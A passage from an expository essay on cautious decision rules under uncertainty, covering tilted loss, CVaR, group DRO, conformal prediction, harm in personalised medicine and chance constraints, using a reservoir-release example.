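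The size of the stakes can also change which option has the lowest tilted loss, but not which has the lowest CVaR. If every loss in the reservoir table were a tenth as large, every CVaR would be too, and Halve would still have the lowest at 5%. With $t$ unchanged, Trim would have the lowest tilted loss. Someone who wants to be cautious about catastrophes and relaxed about small losses therefore has a reason to prefer tilting.

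Neither method helps much if the operator takes her probabilities directly from a short record. If the record contains no extreme storm, she gives that storm a probability of zero, which reweighting leaves unchanged, so Keep's tilted loss is 1.8 million instead of 32.7 million. The worst 5% of recorded cases would be severe storms, for which Trim is best. Sadana and colleagues prove that the tilted loss computed from a record is too low on average. In their insurance example, cautious insurers considerably underestimate their risk even with data on 500 past losses, and the error grows with caution. To correct this, they fit a distribution, taking special care over the largest losses, then simulate records from it to estimate the shortfall and add that back. Applied to home insurance, the correction produced higher and more accurate premiums.

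Sets based on Wasserstein distance let the outcomes change as well as the probabilities, so they can include floods slightly higher than any on record. This distance measures how far outcomes must shift to turn one distribution into another. For most versions of it, however, the worst-case tilted loss is infinite, because shifting a tiny probability very far adds little to the distance but exponentially more to the loss. Sadana and colleagues avoid this problem with a version that limits how far any single outcome can move.

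### Results from machine learning

Much of the experimental evidence is now historical, because it predates 2025 and comes from models far smaller than current ones. It is still informative about what changing the objective can do.

Sagawa and colleagues studied classifiers that do well on average by relying on a shortcut. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, and a model that judges by the background gets many such pictures wrong. The researchers divided the data into groups by label and background and minimised the loss of the group with the highest average loss, a method called group DRO. They did the same for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where the shortcut is gender, and for pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, where the shortcut is words such as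 "never".

| Accuracy on the worst group (%) | Birds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, full training | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, full training | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With full training, the new objective made little or no difference on two of the three tasks. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so even the worst group's loss is close to zero, leaving almost nothing to minimise. Stopping early prevents this, and the two objectives then favour different models. The jump from 6.7% to 86.0% somewhat overstates the benefit of group DRO, because early stopping made ordinary training much worse on the birds. Compared with the better of the two ordinary models, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 26, 47 and about 12 percentage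 points and lowers average accuracy by one to four points, which is still a very good trade-off for anyone who cares about the waterbirds on land.

Tilting has produced similar gains. Li and colleagues trained a shared model on data from 23 vehicle sensors and applied the tilt to the sensors' losses. Accuracy on the worst tenth of the sensors rose from 42.1% to 70.7%, while average accuracy stayed at 85.3%.

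But a large loss can also mean that the record is wrong. On an HIV dataset with one rare case for every twenty common ones, Li and colleagues found that minimising CVaR raised accuracy on the rare class from 50.3% to 62.1%. When they shuffled 30% of the labels at random, it raised accuracy only from 24.0% to 25.2%. Mislabelled examples tend to have large losses, so a method that concentrates on large losses gives these examples more weight. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the same warning about group DRO when one group has much noisier labels than the others.

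Li and colleagues use a negative $t$ to do the reverse and give large losses less weight. In a drug-discovery task with 80% of the training targets corrupted, this cut the prediction error from 4.74 to 1.68. The formula doesn't determine which sign to use. An engineer who finds one extremely high reading in the flood records, for example, has to decide whether it came from a broken gauge or from a storm she should plan for.

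Some of the benefit is available without a new training objective. On the less unbalanced version of the HIV data, Li and colleagues lowered the threshold at which an ordinary model reports the rare class. Its accuracy on that class rose from 82.2% to 91.6%, compared with 91.7% for a strongly tilted model. The tilted model did slightly better overall, at 92.4% compared with 91.7% for the ordinary model with the lower threshold. This resembles an operator who estimates her probabilities in the ordinary way and is cautious when she makes the decision.

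### When the objectives agree

For some losses, the choice among these objectives makes no difference. Suppose a classifier's loss is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The error rate $e$ determines the entire distribution of losses, and the CVaR is $\min(1,e/\tau)$. This never falls as $e$ rises, so minimising the error rate also minimises CVaR. For the worst 5% of cases ($\tau=0.05$), a classifier with 2% errors has a CVaR of 0.4 and one with 4% errors has a CVaR of 0.8.

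Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, calls this "criterion collapse". When the loss has only two possible values, it holds for quantiles, the tilted loss and DRO with the usual distance-based sets. Peirce's two packs of cards are another example, since every draw has one of two outcomes, felicity or woe. The reservoir plans are different because their losses can take many values. If the operator recorded only whether the town flooded, most of the disagreement between the criteria would disappear.

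Group DRO avoids the collapse because it takes into account how errors are distributed across groups, not just the overall error rate. Two classifiers can each be wrong 5% of the time, with one spreading its errors evenly across groups and the other making nearly all of them on waterbirds on land.

Developers usually train on a smoother loss and count errors only afterwards, but this doesn't always avoid the problem. Holland proves that, for two-class problems with common training losses and a model flexible enough to represent any rule, minimising the tilted loss still leads to the lowest error rate. The proof doesn't cover CVaR, and the result can fail if the model is less flexible. Holland also trained networks on four image datasets and picked the settings that gave the best validation accuracy. The best tilt was zero on all four, which is ordinary training. Accuracy is itself an average,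 so tuning for it is likely to favour training on the average loss, and the experiment doesn't show that tilting is useless. Selecting a cautious model requires measuring something other than accuracy.

### Predictions in the form of sets

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) combine a set of distributions with an average over the worst fraction of cases. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, they train models to output a credal set, a set of plausible distributions, instead of a single prediction. They argue that CVaR alone relies on an estimate that may be wrong, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule alone may allow a severe risk whose probability is well known.

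Their sets come from relative likelihood. A distribution stays in the set if it makes the data at least some fraction $\alpha$ as probable as the best-fitting distribution does. For the reservoir, $\alpha=0.15$ gives roughly a 95% confidence range. If one storm in a hundred was extreme, the set contains values of $p$ from about 0.06% to 4.3%. If none was, it contains values up to 1.9%. An operator who minimises the largest expected loss chooses Halve in both cases, whereas one who plugs in the recorded frequency chooses Trim in the first and Keep in the second. The minimising operator becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates, moving to Trim after about 122 storms without an extreme one and to Keep after about 275.

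For a neural network, the relevant record is less obvious. Löhr and colleagues count the training examples that resemble the new case, judging resemblance by the network's internal representation. A case with few similar examples gets a wide set of probabilities. On deliberately degraded pictures of blood cells, the sets widened as accuracy fell, while those from earlier methods barely changed. In a test on tissue images, their full method matched or beat the rival methods on CVaR at every level of degradation, but its average loss was slightly higher when the images were nearly clean.

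They also simulated a car that can take a long safe road or a shorter one through three hazardous places. The short road is better on average, but about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. An agent that maximised its estimated average reward always took the short road. An agent that minimised CVaR under a single estimate also took it while the data contained no crash, because it estimated the danger at zero. The agent with credal sets always took the safe road and never crashed. This clearly shows what the set adds, but a flat ban on hazardous places would have done just as well, and the test doesn't show that the method can recognise a risk worth taking. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the network's representation, and leave open whether it can offer formal guarantees.

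### How wide to make the set

With two settings to adjust, caution can pile up. The table gives the reservoir plan that each combination selects.

| What the operator believes about $p$ | Average of all cases | Worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 1% | Trim | Halve | Empty |
| It is between 0.5% and 3% | Halve | Empty | Empty |
| It could be anything | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Either precaution alone changes her choice from Trim to Halve. Together they change it to Empty, because extreme storms, at a probability of 3%, make up 60% of the worst 5% of cases, and Halve's average over those cases is 39 million. She is then acting as if an extreme storm had a probability of 60%. If the true probability is 1%, Empty costs 19.8 million more than Trim on average, whereas Halve costs only 2.5 million more.

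Caution can also be applied twice by accident. Löhr and colleagues show that a model trained to minimise CVaR will generally misstate the probabilities, because the objective rewards it. In their example, the true chances of two outcomes are 80% and 20%, but the forecast that does best on large logarithmic losses is about 61% and 39%. An operator who mistook the 39% for the true probability and then applied a cautious decision rule would be allowing for the same danger twice.

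One objection is that somebody has to choose the set, and that this is no less arbitrary than choosing a prior. The operator's decision depends on the top of her range. She picks Trim if it is 1.5% and Halve if it is 1.6%, and a value just outside the range has no effect. Sagawa and colleagues could define useful groups because they knew in advance which shortcuts the models would learn, but a group that nobody has thought of gets no special protection. They also warn that broad, general-purpose sets can lead to models trained to handle implausible distributions.

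I think the complaint is right about the set but proves less than it seems to. Its importance depends on how often a reasonable change in the set alters the decision.

With one extreme storm on record, the operator chooses Halve for any cut-off $\alpha$ from about 89% down to one in a billion billion, so people who disagree widely about $\alpha$ could still release the same amount of water. With no extreme storm on record, the cut-off affects the decision, since she chooses Halve at 15% and Trim at 25%. She can check whether the cut-off matters by repeating the calculation with other sets, and she can work out the premium for each before deciding.

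### Plans and later choices

Another objection is that these rules can lead a person to abandon her own plans. Suppose the operator has already released half the water and can release the rest tomorrow, once she learns from a forecast whether the storm will be calm. Today, she compares two plans by their average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The average is 23 million if she stops at Halve regardless of the forecast and 30 million if she empties the reservoir unless the forecast is calm, so she plans to stop at Halve.

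If the forecast then rules out a calm storm, the probability of an extreme one rises to 10%. The worst 5% of the remaining cases are now all extreme storms, in which Halve loses 55 million and Empty loses 30 million, so she empties the reservoir. Yesterday she knew this forecast was possible and had decided to stop at Halve if it came. Minimizing expected loss still favors Halve after the bad forecast, because its expected loss is 19 million, well below Empty's 30 million.

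She could stick to the original plan, as a resolute chooser would. She could also use the tilted loss, since Sadana and colleagues count consistency over time among its advantages. It is consistent because it is a form of expected utility, but for the same reason it can't accommodate Ellsberg's choices. If she starts from equal probabilities for the three colours, it makes her indifferent between red and black.

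Using a set of distributions causes the same problem in the urn example. Someone prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. Her bet now wins only if the ball is black, which has a lowest chance of zero, so she would rather bet on red, whose lowest chance is one third. She can remove the conflict by enlarging her set to combine any chance of yellow with any possible split between red and black. But the enlarged set ignores the one thing she knew for certain about the black and yellow balls, that there are sixty of them. It includes an urn with only red balls, and it makes her prefer "red or yellow" from the start.

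The objection doesn't apply to an operator who has to choose tonight and can't act again, because she has no later choice that could conflict with her plan. It matters more for a dam with several gates and several forecasts. Its operator should decide at the outset whether "the worst 5%" means 5% of all storms or 5% of the storms still possible when she next checks the forecast.

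## Guarantees for the individual case

A patient who asks whether an operation is safe wants to know what will happen to her, but her doctor can usually answer only with figures from other patients. A cautious objective such as CVaR doesn't change this, because it still needs probabilities estimated from a group. Statisticians have tried to give stronger guarantees for individual cases, with mixed success.

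### Which group a person belongs to

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks for the probability that a man called Sam will die within twelve months. An insurer can look up the death rate among men of Sam's age, or among men of his age who also smoke and drink as he does. The rates differ, and Sam belongs to both groups. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In the notation of *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024), it arises whenever a person belongs to groups $S_i$ and $S_j$ for which

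$$\Pr(\text{event}\mid S_i)\neq\Pr(\text{event}\mid S_j).$$

The operator can have the same problem. Suppose 2% of winter storms are extreme but only 0.5% of storms from the west are, and tonight's storm is a winter storm from the west. Halve has the lowest expected loss if she uses the 2% figure, but Keep does if she uses 0.5%.

Using the narrowest group is an imperfect remedy, because each detail the insurer adds leaves fewer people who match Sam, until only Sam is left. Small groups also give poor estimates, as short storm records do. Dawid sees little reason to think the rate would settle as the details accumulate. With enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, even a coin toss might become predictable, and the probability of heads would then be 0 or 1.

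Sometimes neither group is narrower than the other. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One estimate of his chance of failing is the share of his other exams that he fails, and another is the share of other students who fail statistics. A forecaster should use both, by judging how able Karl is and how hard the exam is, but Dawid says it is far from obvious how to do this.

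Even if a group's risk figure is correct, we cannot infer each member's risk from it. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) defines a group's risk as the average of its members' risks. A 35% risk of violence could therefore mean that each member has a 35% chance of becoming violent, or that 35% of them are certain to and the rest certain not to.

People easily read a group's risk as their own. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the number to the website of a genetic testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The figure described other carriers, but she could still sensibly act on it because she had nothing better.

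Some critics of risk scores for offenders have tried to express this gap as a margin of error. In their example, which Dawid quotes, a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. They gave the player's success rate a 95% interval of 66–82% over a hundred deals and 12–99% on a single deal. Dawid objects that the player either wins or loses a single deal, so his success rate on it can only be 0% or 100%. His chance of winning is exactly 75%, and he is uncertain only about which card will turn up.

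### Checking forecasts against the record

Dawid also tries starting from the individual case. A forecaster assigns each case a probability by any method she likes, and we then compare her forecasts with what happens. At a minimum, her average forecast should match the overall frequency of the event. This test is weak, because if it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces 50% will pass.

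A stricter test compares forecasts with frequencies within subsets of cases, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. The tester may pick any subset using only information the forecaster had. Dawid shows that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts must converge as cases accumulate. Group frequencies therefore almost determine the probabilities for individual cases.

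But those probabilities depend on what the forecaster knows. A doctor who has seen a patient's genetic test and one who hasn't can give her different risks and both pass, without either making a mistake. The result also concerns an endless series of cases, and Dawid warns that nobody can typically compute the forecasts that would pass. For the operator's storm, the result supports the modest rule that she should use whatever she knows that would change her choice, and not expect tonight's weather to show whether 1% was right.

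### Coverage for everyone and coverage on average

Conformal prediction works with any prediction method. It puts a range around each prediction, with a guarantee about how often the range contains the true outcome, and does not address individual probabilities.

Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients will need to recover. It takes $n$ past patients whom it didn't use to build the predictor, and lists the sizes of the errors. To get ranges that are right with probability at least $1-\alpha$, it finds the error in position

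$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counting up from the smallest, and adds and subtracts that error from each new prediction. With 99 past patients and a target of 90%, it uses the 90th smallest error.

The guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means the order of the patients carries no information. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the hundred places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest ninety. This holds even if the predictor is bad, although a bad predictor gives wide ranges.

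Statisticians call this marginal coverage because the 90% is an average over all patients and over the past records the hospital might have had. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have the common form of a disease and 100 have a rare form. The ranges could contain the true outcome for all 900 and for none of the 100. The hospital would have kept its promise, but a doctor who told a patient with the rare form that her range was 90% reliable would badly mislead her.

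She would want conditional coverage, which requires

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

for every possible set of features $x$, where $Y$ is the outcome and $C(X)$ the range. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why nobody can promise this without assumptions. If features vary continuously, the record contains nobody exactly like her. A method that assumes nothing about how outcomes vary between similar patients can't exclude any outcome for her. To keep the promise for every possible population, it would have to give ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

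Barber and her co-authors then consider a weaker guarantee, 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use ranges that miss only 1% of all patients. Even if every miss falls in the same tenth, that tenth still has 90% coverage. They prove that no assumption-free method can do much better. For groups as small as 1% of the population, the hospital would need 99.9% coverage overall, and its ranges would probably be too wide to be useful.

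A hospital can achieve coverage for groups that it lists in advance. It calibrates each group separately, which takes at least nine past cases per group for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. A patient who belongs to several listed groups can be given the widest of their ranges, which maintains the coverage for every one of those groups. This is a real improvement for the patients with the rare disease if the hospital has listed them as a group. The reference-class problem remains, because the hospital must still decide which groups deserve a guarantee.

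Even perfect coverage would not account for the size of the loss when the range is wrong. In the reservoir example, a forecast that always gives "calm" has 90% coverage, and one that always gives "calm or severe" has 99%. Suppose the operator picks the plan whose largest loss within the forecast is smallest. She chooses Keep under the first forecast and Trim under the second. With Trim, she can truthfully promise the town a 99% probability that she will lose no more than 8 million, but she loses 500 million in the remaining 1% of cases.

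### A certificate for a chosen decision

*Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment* (Zhou, Orfanoudaki and Zhu, 2025) attaches the guarantee to the decision instead of the prediction. A doctor or planner proposes a decision, and the paper's method, CREDO, gives an upper bound on the probability that some other decision would have turned out better. The method is meant for cases such as a storm that will either miss a region or do major damage, where a plan based on the average outcome could suit neither.

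The method first works out the set of outcomes for which the proposed decision would be the best one. A model trained on past cases then simulates an outcome for the new case. If the simulated outcome lies inside the set, the method draws the largest ball around it that fits inside the set, and uses past errors to bound the chance that the real outcome falls outside the ball. If the simulated outcome lies outside the set, the method records a risk of 100%. The method repeats this for many simulated outcomes and averages the results.

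Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is marginal. The bound is valid on average over past records and new cases, so it can be too low for the case at hand.

A more serious problem for high-stakes decisions is that the certificates bound the probability that a plan is not the best, regardless of how far it falls short. Keep is the best plan if the storm is calm, so its probability of not being best is only 10%. The figure is 91% for Trim, 99% for Empty and 100% for Halve, which is always beaten by some other plan. An operator who picked the plan with the best certificate would therefore keep all her water. Zhou and colleagues offer the method as a check on human decisions and don't recommend choosing plans this way. But even as a check, it treats falling short of the best plan by 5 million the same as falling short by 970 million.

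### Deaths caused and deaths prevented

A patient might also ask whether a treatment would make a difference to her in particular. Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients survive without a treatment and 60% with it. Each patient is either treated or not, so nobody can observe what would have happened to her otherwise. The trial results are therefore consistent with both columns of this table, and with everything in between.

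| What would happen to the patient | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 50% | 10% |
| Survives only if treated | 10% | 50% |
| Survives only if untreated | 0% | 40% |
| Dies either way | 40% | 0% |

The treatment may kill nobody who would otherwise have lived, or it may kill 40% of patients and save 50%.

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, think treatment decisions should depend on how a drug affects individuals, even when its average effect is the same. They imagine a drug that relieves pain, and a trial in which 10% of patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug might have no effect on anyone's survival, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They expect everyone to accept the drug in the first case. In the second, they think it would scare away people who don't urgently need the relief and give hope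 to those whose suffering has become unbearable.

They also show that a survey of patients who chose for themselves can reveal harm that a trial alone can't. In their main example, 49% of men survive with a drug in a trial and 21% without it. In the survey, 70% of men take the drug, and 70% of both takers and decliners survive. The takers who survive make up 49% of all men, and the trial shows that only 49% can survive on the drug. So all the men who decline it would die if they took it. Since 70% of that 30% live without it, the drug would kill 21% of all men. The trial results for women are practically the same, but only 27% of the women who take the drug survive, and similar arithmetic shows that the drug would harm no women.

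This assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people, and that a patient responds to a drug in the same way whether she chose it or a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl themselves note that clinical experts rarely rely on the second assumption. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, think the first is even less plausible than the usual assumption that a trial represents its patients. They cite an arthritis trial with two nearly identical parts, in which patients taking the same drug had different outcomes in each part.

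Even if the 21% is correct, it changes the decision about a man only if a death the drug causes counts for more than a death it could have prevented. This seems to be the weakest premise in the case for using such figures, at least from the patient's point of view. In the example with 50% and 60%, treatment raises a patient's chance of survival by ten points in both columns of the table, so if she only wants to live, it is hard to see why she should care which column is true.

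Dawid and Senn recommend that the doctor compare the patient's chance of recovery with and without treatment, given everything she knows about the patient, and choose the option with the higher chance. No other rule that uses the same information leads to more recoveries. A doctor who required the chance of benefit to be more than three times the chance of harm would refuse to treat the men, since their 49% chance of benefit is less than three times their 21% chance of harm. Their survival rate would then be 21% instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it difficult to see how that could be ethical.

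Dawid and Senn's argument is strong if only recoveries matter, but the other side disputes that premise. A doctor who takes "first, do no harm" seriously may accept fewer recoveries to avoid killing people who would have lived. The argument also depends on the trial's results applying to this patient. Dawid and Senn admit that the exact rates probably won't apply, and rely on the direction of the effect being the same, but the direction can also differ for a patient unlike those in the trial.

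The two sides disagree less about what to do next. If the doctor can ask a man whether he would take the drug if free to choose, she should treat him only if he says yes, and 70% of men would then survive. Dawid and Senn reach this answer by treating his reply as another patient characteristic. Mueller and Pearl reach the same 70% by imagining a medical marker that identifies the men the drug would kill. A high estimate of harm is therefore a good reason to look for such a marker, whether or not one thinks some deaths should count more than others.

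### Whether weighting harm is coherent

Some critics argue that giving extra weight to harm is irrational. In an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil, a person must play Russian roulette with a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose he regards the first gun as the default and values a life saved by switching half as much as a life saved by not switching. If the two guns' results are independent, switching saves him with probability 6/42 and kills him with probability 5/42. Halving the weight of the first outcome reduces 6/42 to 3/42, which is less than 5/42, so he keeps the more dangerous gun.

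Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, accept the arithmetic but deny that it reveals an inconsistency. They prove that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if each outcome includes what would have happened under the other options. If outcomes include only what actually happens, the preferences can violate the axioms, and in one version they can form a cycle.

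They add that the same weights look sensible for a judge who can release a defendant or impose cash bail, where 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest after release and 6/7 under bail. They may be right, but bail restricts everyone who can't pay it, including people who would never have been rearrested either way. Assigning an ordinary loss to imposing bail could explain the judge's caution without any comparison to what would have happened otherwise. The proof shows that a doctor can weight harm consistently, but it gives her no reason to do so.

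A doctor who does weight harm still has to act without knowing how much there is. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, point out that she may need only an upper limit. If she requires the chance of benefit $B$ to exceed $k$ times the chance of harm $H$, then, because $B-H$ equals the average effect $E$, she should treat whenever

$$H<\frac{E}{k-1}.$$

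Dawid and Senn gave an example in which $E$ is 28% and $H$ could be anything from 0 to 12%, to show that harm remains unknown even with survey data. But with $k=3$ the limit on $H$ is 14%, so the doctor can treat without knowing more. She can't do so in the example with 50% and 60%, because the limit is 5% and the trial data are consistent with harm of up to 40%.

Watson and Beckers assume that the treatment never reduces the chance of survival for any type of patient, which lowers the upper limit on the probability of harm in the same example from 40% to about 22%. However, each patient's outcome in their model depends partly on chance, so harm includes bad luck. A pill that does nothing, given to patients who each have a 50% chance of survival, has a 25% probability of harm, because a patient may by chance survive without the pill but die with it. This makes the measure a poor guide to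 danger. Watson and Beckers recognise the problem and suggest that a doctor could use the figure for an ineffective treatment as a baseline when deciding how heavily to weight harm.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the two approaches always agree about whether the data reveal harm. In the drug example, both would find harm among the men who decline the drug, since 70% of them survive without it and none would survive with it. The remaining dispute is about how much weight harm should have, and about harm that no available data can detect.

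### One patient or many

Physicians seem to decide differently when they think about one patient than when they think about a group. In *Discrepancy between medical decisions for individual patients and for groups*, Redelmeier and Tversky (1990) gave physicians hypothetical cases with the same medical facts, describing either a single patient or a group of comparable patients. Physicians who read about one patient were more likely to order an extra test that had a small chance of finding something serious, and to want to examine the patient in person rather than follow up by telephone.

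Expected loss can't explain the difference, because the average loss per patient is the same for one patient as for a thousand. The group version may have made physicians think about costs, and the individual version about the patient's worries. The experiment doesn't show which response is mistaken. But a physician who would order the test for each patient and also advise against testing the whole group has to change one of her answers, since the group consists only of those patients.

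### Clinicians against formulas

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts a dispute among psychologists in the 1940s over whether group frequencies should guide decisions about individuals at all. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. He thought that this delinquent was certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and that someone who knew all the causes could tell which. A few years later, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill responded to doctors who said the same of patients by asking how a doctor could learn anything from earlier patients if every patient is unique.

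Hill's question is the more useful one because nobody knows all the causes, though Allport may be right about them. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl used it to compare clinicians with formulas. He asked which is right more often when both have the same data about a person and must choose among a few possible outcomes, and he collected other researchers' studies that compared the two.

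In the earliest study he found, from 1928, Ernest Burgess scored prisoners on 21 factors, such as whether a man had held a job, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists judged the same kinds of cases.

| Share of predictions that proved correct | First psychiatrist | Second psychiatrist | Burgess's score |
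|---|---|---|---|
| Men judged unlikely to violate parole | 85% | 80% | 86% |
| Men judged likely to violate parole | 30% | 51% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the score gave a prediction for every man. Later reviews had similar results. In one review of 136 predictions, mechanical rules did clearly better in 46% of cases, clinicians did clearly better in under 6%, and the two did about equally well in 48%. In another review, of 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

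Recht thinks that the scoring largely decides the result. Suppose a fraction $q_x$ of the people with recorded features $x$ turn out to reoffend, and $S(p,y)$ is the penalty for predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$, where 1 means reoffending. Everyone with the same features gets the same prediction, so the lowest average penalty comes from choosing, for each $x$, the $p$ that minimises

$$q_x\,S(p,1)+(1-q_x)\,S(p,0).$$

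The rule uses only one fact about the individual, which is the rate for people with the same recorded characteristics. Such a rule is bound to be hard to beat once both sides agree to average the scores.

This calculation explains a good deal of why statistical rules win, but it doesn't fully support Recht's claim that they do so "almost by definition". It finds the best prediction using the true rates, which are known only in hindsight. A real formula has to estimate those rates from old cases, and Recht stresses that formulas become outdated as populations change. Clinicians could in principle have outperformed the formula on average if they had often noticed something important that it lacked.

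Meehl considered the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A clinician would notice the broken leg, which a table of past Fridays leaves out. Meehl proposed recording how often clinicians are right when they overrule the formula because a case seems special. If they do worse than the formula in those cases, their feeling that a case is different is not a good reason to overrule it.

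Recht objects that people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average. This is true, but it does little to support relying on a doctor's hunch over a formula. If a patient must rely on one or the other, and knows only that the formula is right more often for people like her, she is more likely to get a correct prediction from the formula, so her concern for her own case is a reason to prefer it.

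A patient's interest diverges from the accuracy score when some errors are much worse than others. In Manski's example of a clinician who can monitor a patient or treat her, a nearly harmless treatment is worth giving once the probability of illness exceeds 10%. A formula that predicts "healthy" for patients with a 20% risk will be right four times out of five, but a doctor who acts on that prediction will treat none of them when she should treat them all. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes a related criticism of the whole literature. It argues that the studies compare predictions of illness, which reveal little about whether doctors or formulas judge its probability better, so they don't suffice to show that doctors should have to follow guidelines.

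## Limits on the chance of disaster

The town can still flood even if the forecast is right 99% of the time. To limit that risk directly, the operator could decide what counts as a disaster, set a maximum probability for it, and reject every plan that exceeds the maximum. She would then need another objective, usually expected loss, to choose among the remaining plans.

### Safety first

The British economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule of this kind for investors in 1952. Roy thought that an investor cares first about avoiding ruin, so she should choose the portfolio with the smallest chance of ending below a disaster level. For losses, with a disaster level $d$, the rule is

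$$\min_a P\big(L(a)\ge d\big).$$

According to *Roy's safety-first portfolio principle in financial risk management of disastrous events*, Roy also required the investor's expected final wealth to be at least the disaster level.

An investor rarely knows the whole distribution of her losses, so Roy used only its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that any quantity lies at least $k$ standard deviations from its mean is at most $1/k^2$. If $d$ is above the mean, it follows that

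$$P(L\ge d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{(d-\mu)^2}.$$

Roy's practical rule minimises the right side, so it favours the option whose expected loss is the most standard deviations away from disaster. If losses follow a bell curve, this gives the same choice as minimising the true probability of disaster. In *Safety Third*, Pav (2015) adapts the rule to other distributions by adding corrections for their shape.

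The reservoir's losses are far from a bell curve. With a disaster level of 100 million, the bound performs badly.

| Plan | True chance of disaster | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Chebyshev bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1% | 11.8 | 99.5 | above 100% |
| Trim | 1% | 10.22 | 49.2 | 30% |
| Halve | 0 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 0.25% |
| Empty | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The bound overstates Trim's danger thirtyfold. It also selects Empty, whose loss never varies, although Halve's loss can't reach 100 million either and is less than half as large on average. Investors face the same problem when a riskless asset pays more than the disaster level, because it has no spread and so ranks first. Jansen and colleagues (2000) recall in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* that people used to regard safety-first as impractical.

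### Chance constraints and satisficing

Even with exact probabilities, an operator who follows Roy's rule will pay any price to make a disaster slightly less likely. In 1959, Abraham Charnes and William Cooper published an alternative that stops at a stated level of safety. They minimised expected cost subject to what they called a chance constraint:

$$\min_a EL(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(L(a)>\ell\big)\le\alpha.$$

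Suppose the operator will accept at most a 0.5% chance of losing more than 100 million. Only Halve and Empty meet this limit, and she chooses Halve because it has the lower expected loss. If she raises the limit to 1%, Keep and Trim become acceptable too, and she chooses Trim.

The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon doubted that people minimise anything in most decisions. In the 1950s, he described what he called satisficing, in which a person sets a standard for what is good enough and takes the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, can fix a price in advance and accept the first offer that reaches it, without knowing what later buyers would have paid.

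The result of satisficing can depend on the order of the search. If the operator wants a plan that never loses more than 100 million and starts with the smallest release, she stops at Halve. If she starts with the largest, she stops at Empty. Satisficing makes sense when each further option takes time to find or assess, but she already has all four plans and can compare the two acceptable ones with no extra effort.

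### The price implied by a limit

A limit on the chance of disaster looks like a refusal to put a price on disaster, but the choice still implies one. Suppose the operator has no limit and adds a surcharge of $c$ million to any loss above 100 million. Trim's expected loss becomes $10.22+0.01c$, while Halve's stays at 12.7. She therefore prefers Halve when

$$c>\frac{12.7-10.22}{0.01}=248.$$

At a 0.5% limit, she chooses as if a disaster cost at least 248 million more than the amount in the table. If she thinks the extra 248 million is too high, she should reconsider the limit.

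Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, derives the surcharge from the axioms of expected utility. If an investor accepts those axioms and compares portfolios only by expected wealth and the probability of ruin, her utility must equal her wealth, less a fixed surcharge whenever her wealth falls below the survival level. A strict limit on the probability of ruin breaks the axioms, because no gain in expected wealth can make up for exceeding the limit even slightly.

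The reservoir example shows the conflict with independence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the government will take over the dam just before the storm and pay all the costs, whichever plan the operator has set. Trim's chance of costing her more than 100 million falls from 1% to 0.4%, which meets her 0.5% limit, so she switches to it. Yet her plan matters only if the government stays out, and in that case she faces the original storm, for which she preferred Halve. With a surcharge of more than 248 million instead of the limit, she would choose Halve with or without the possible takeover.

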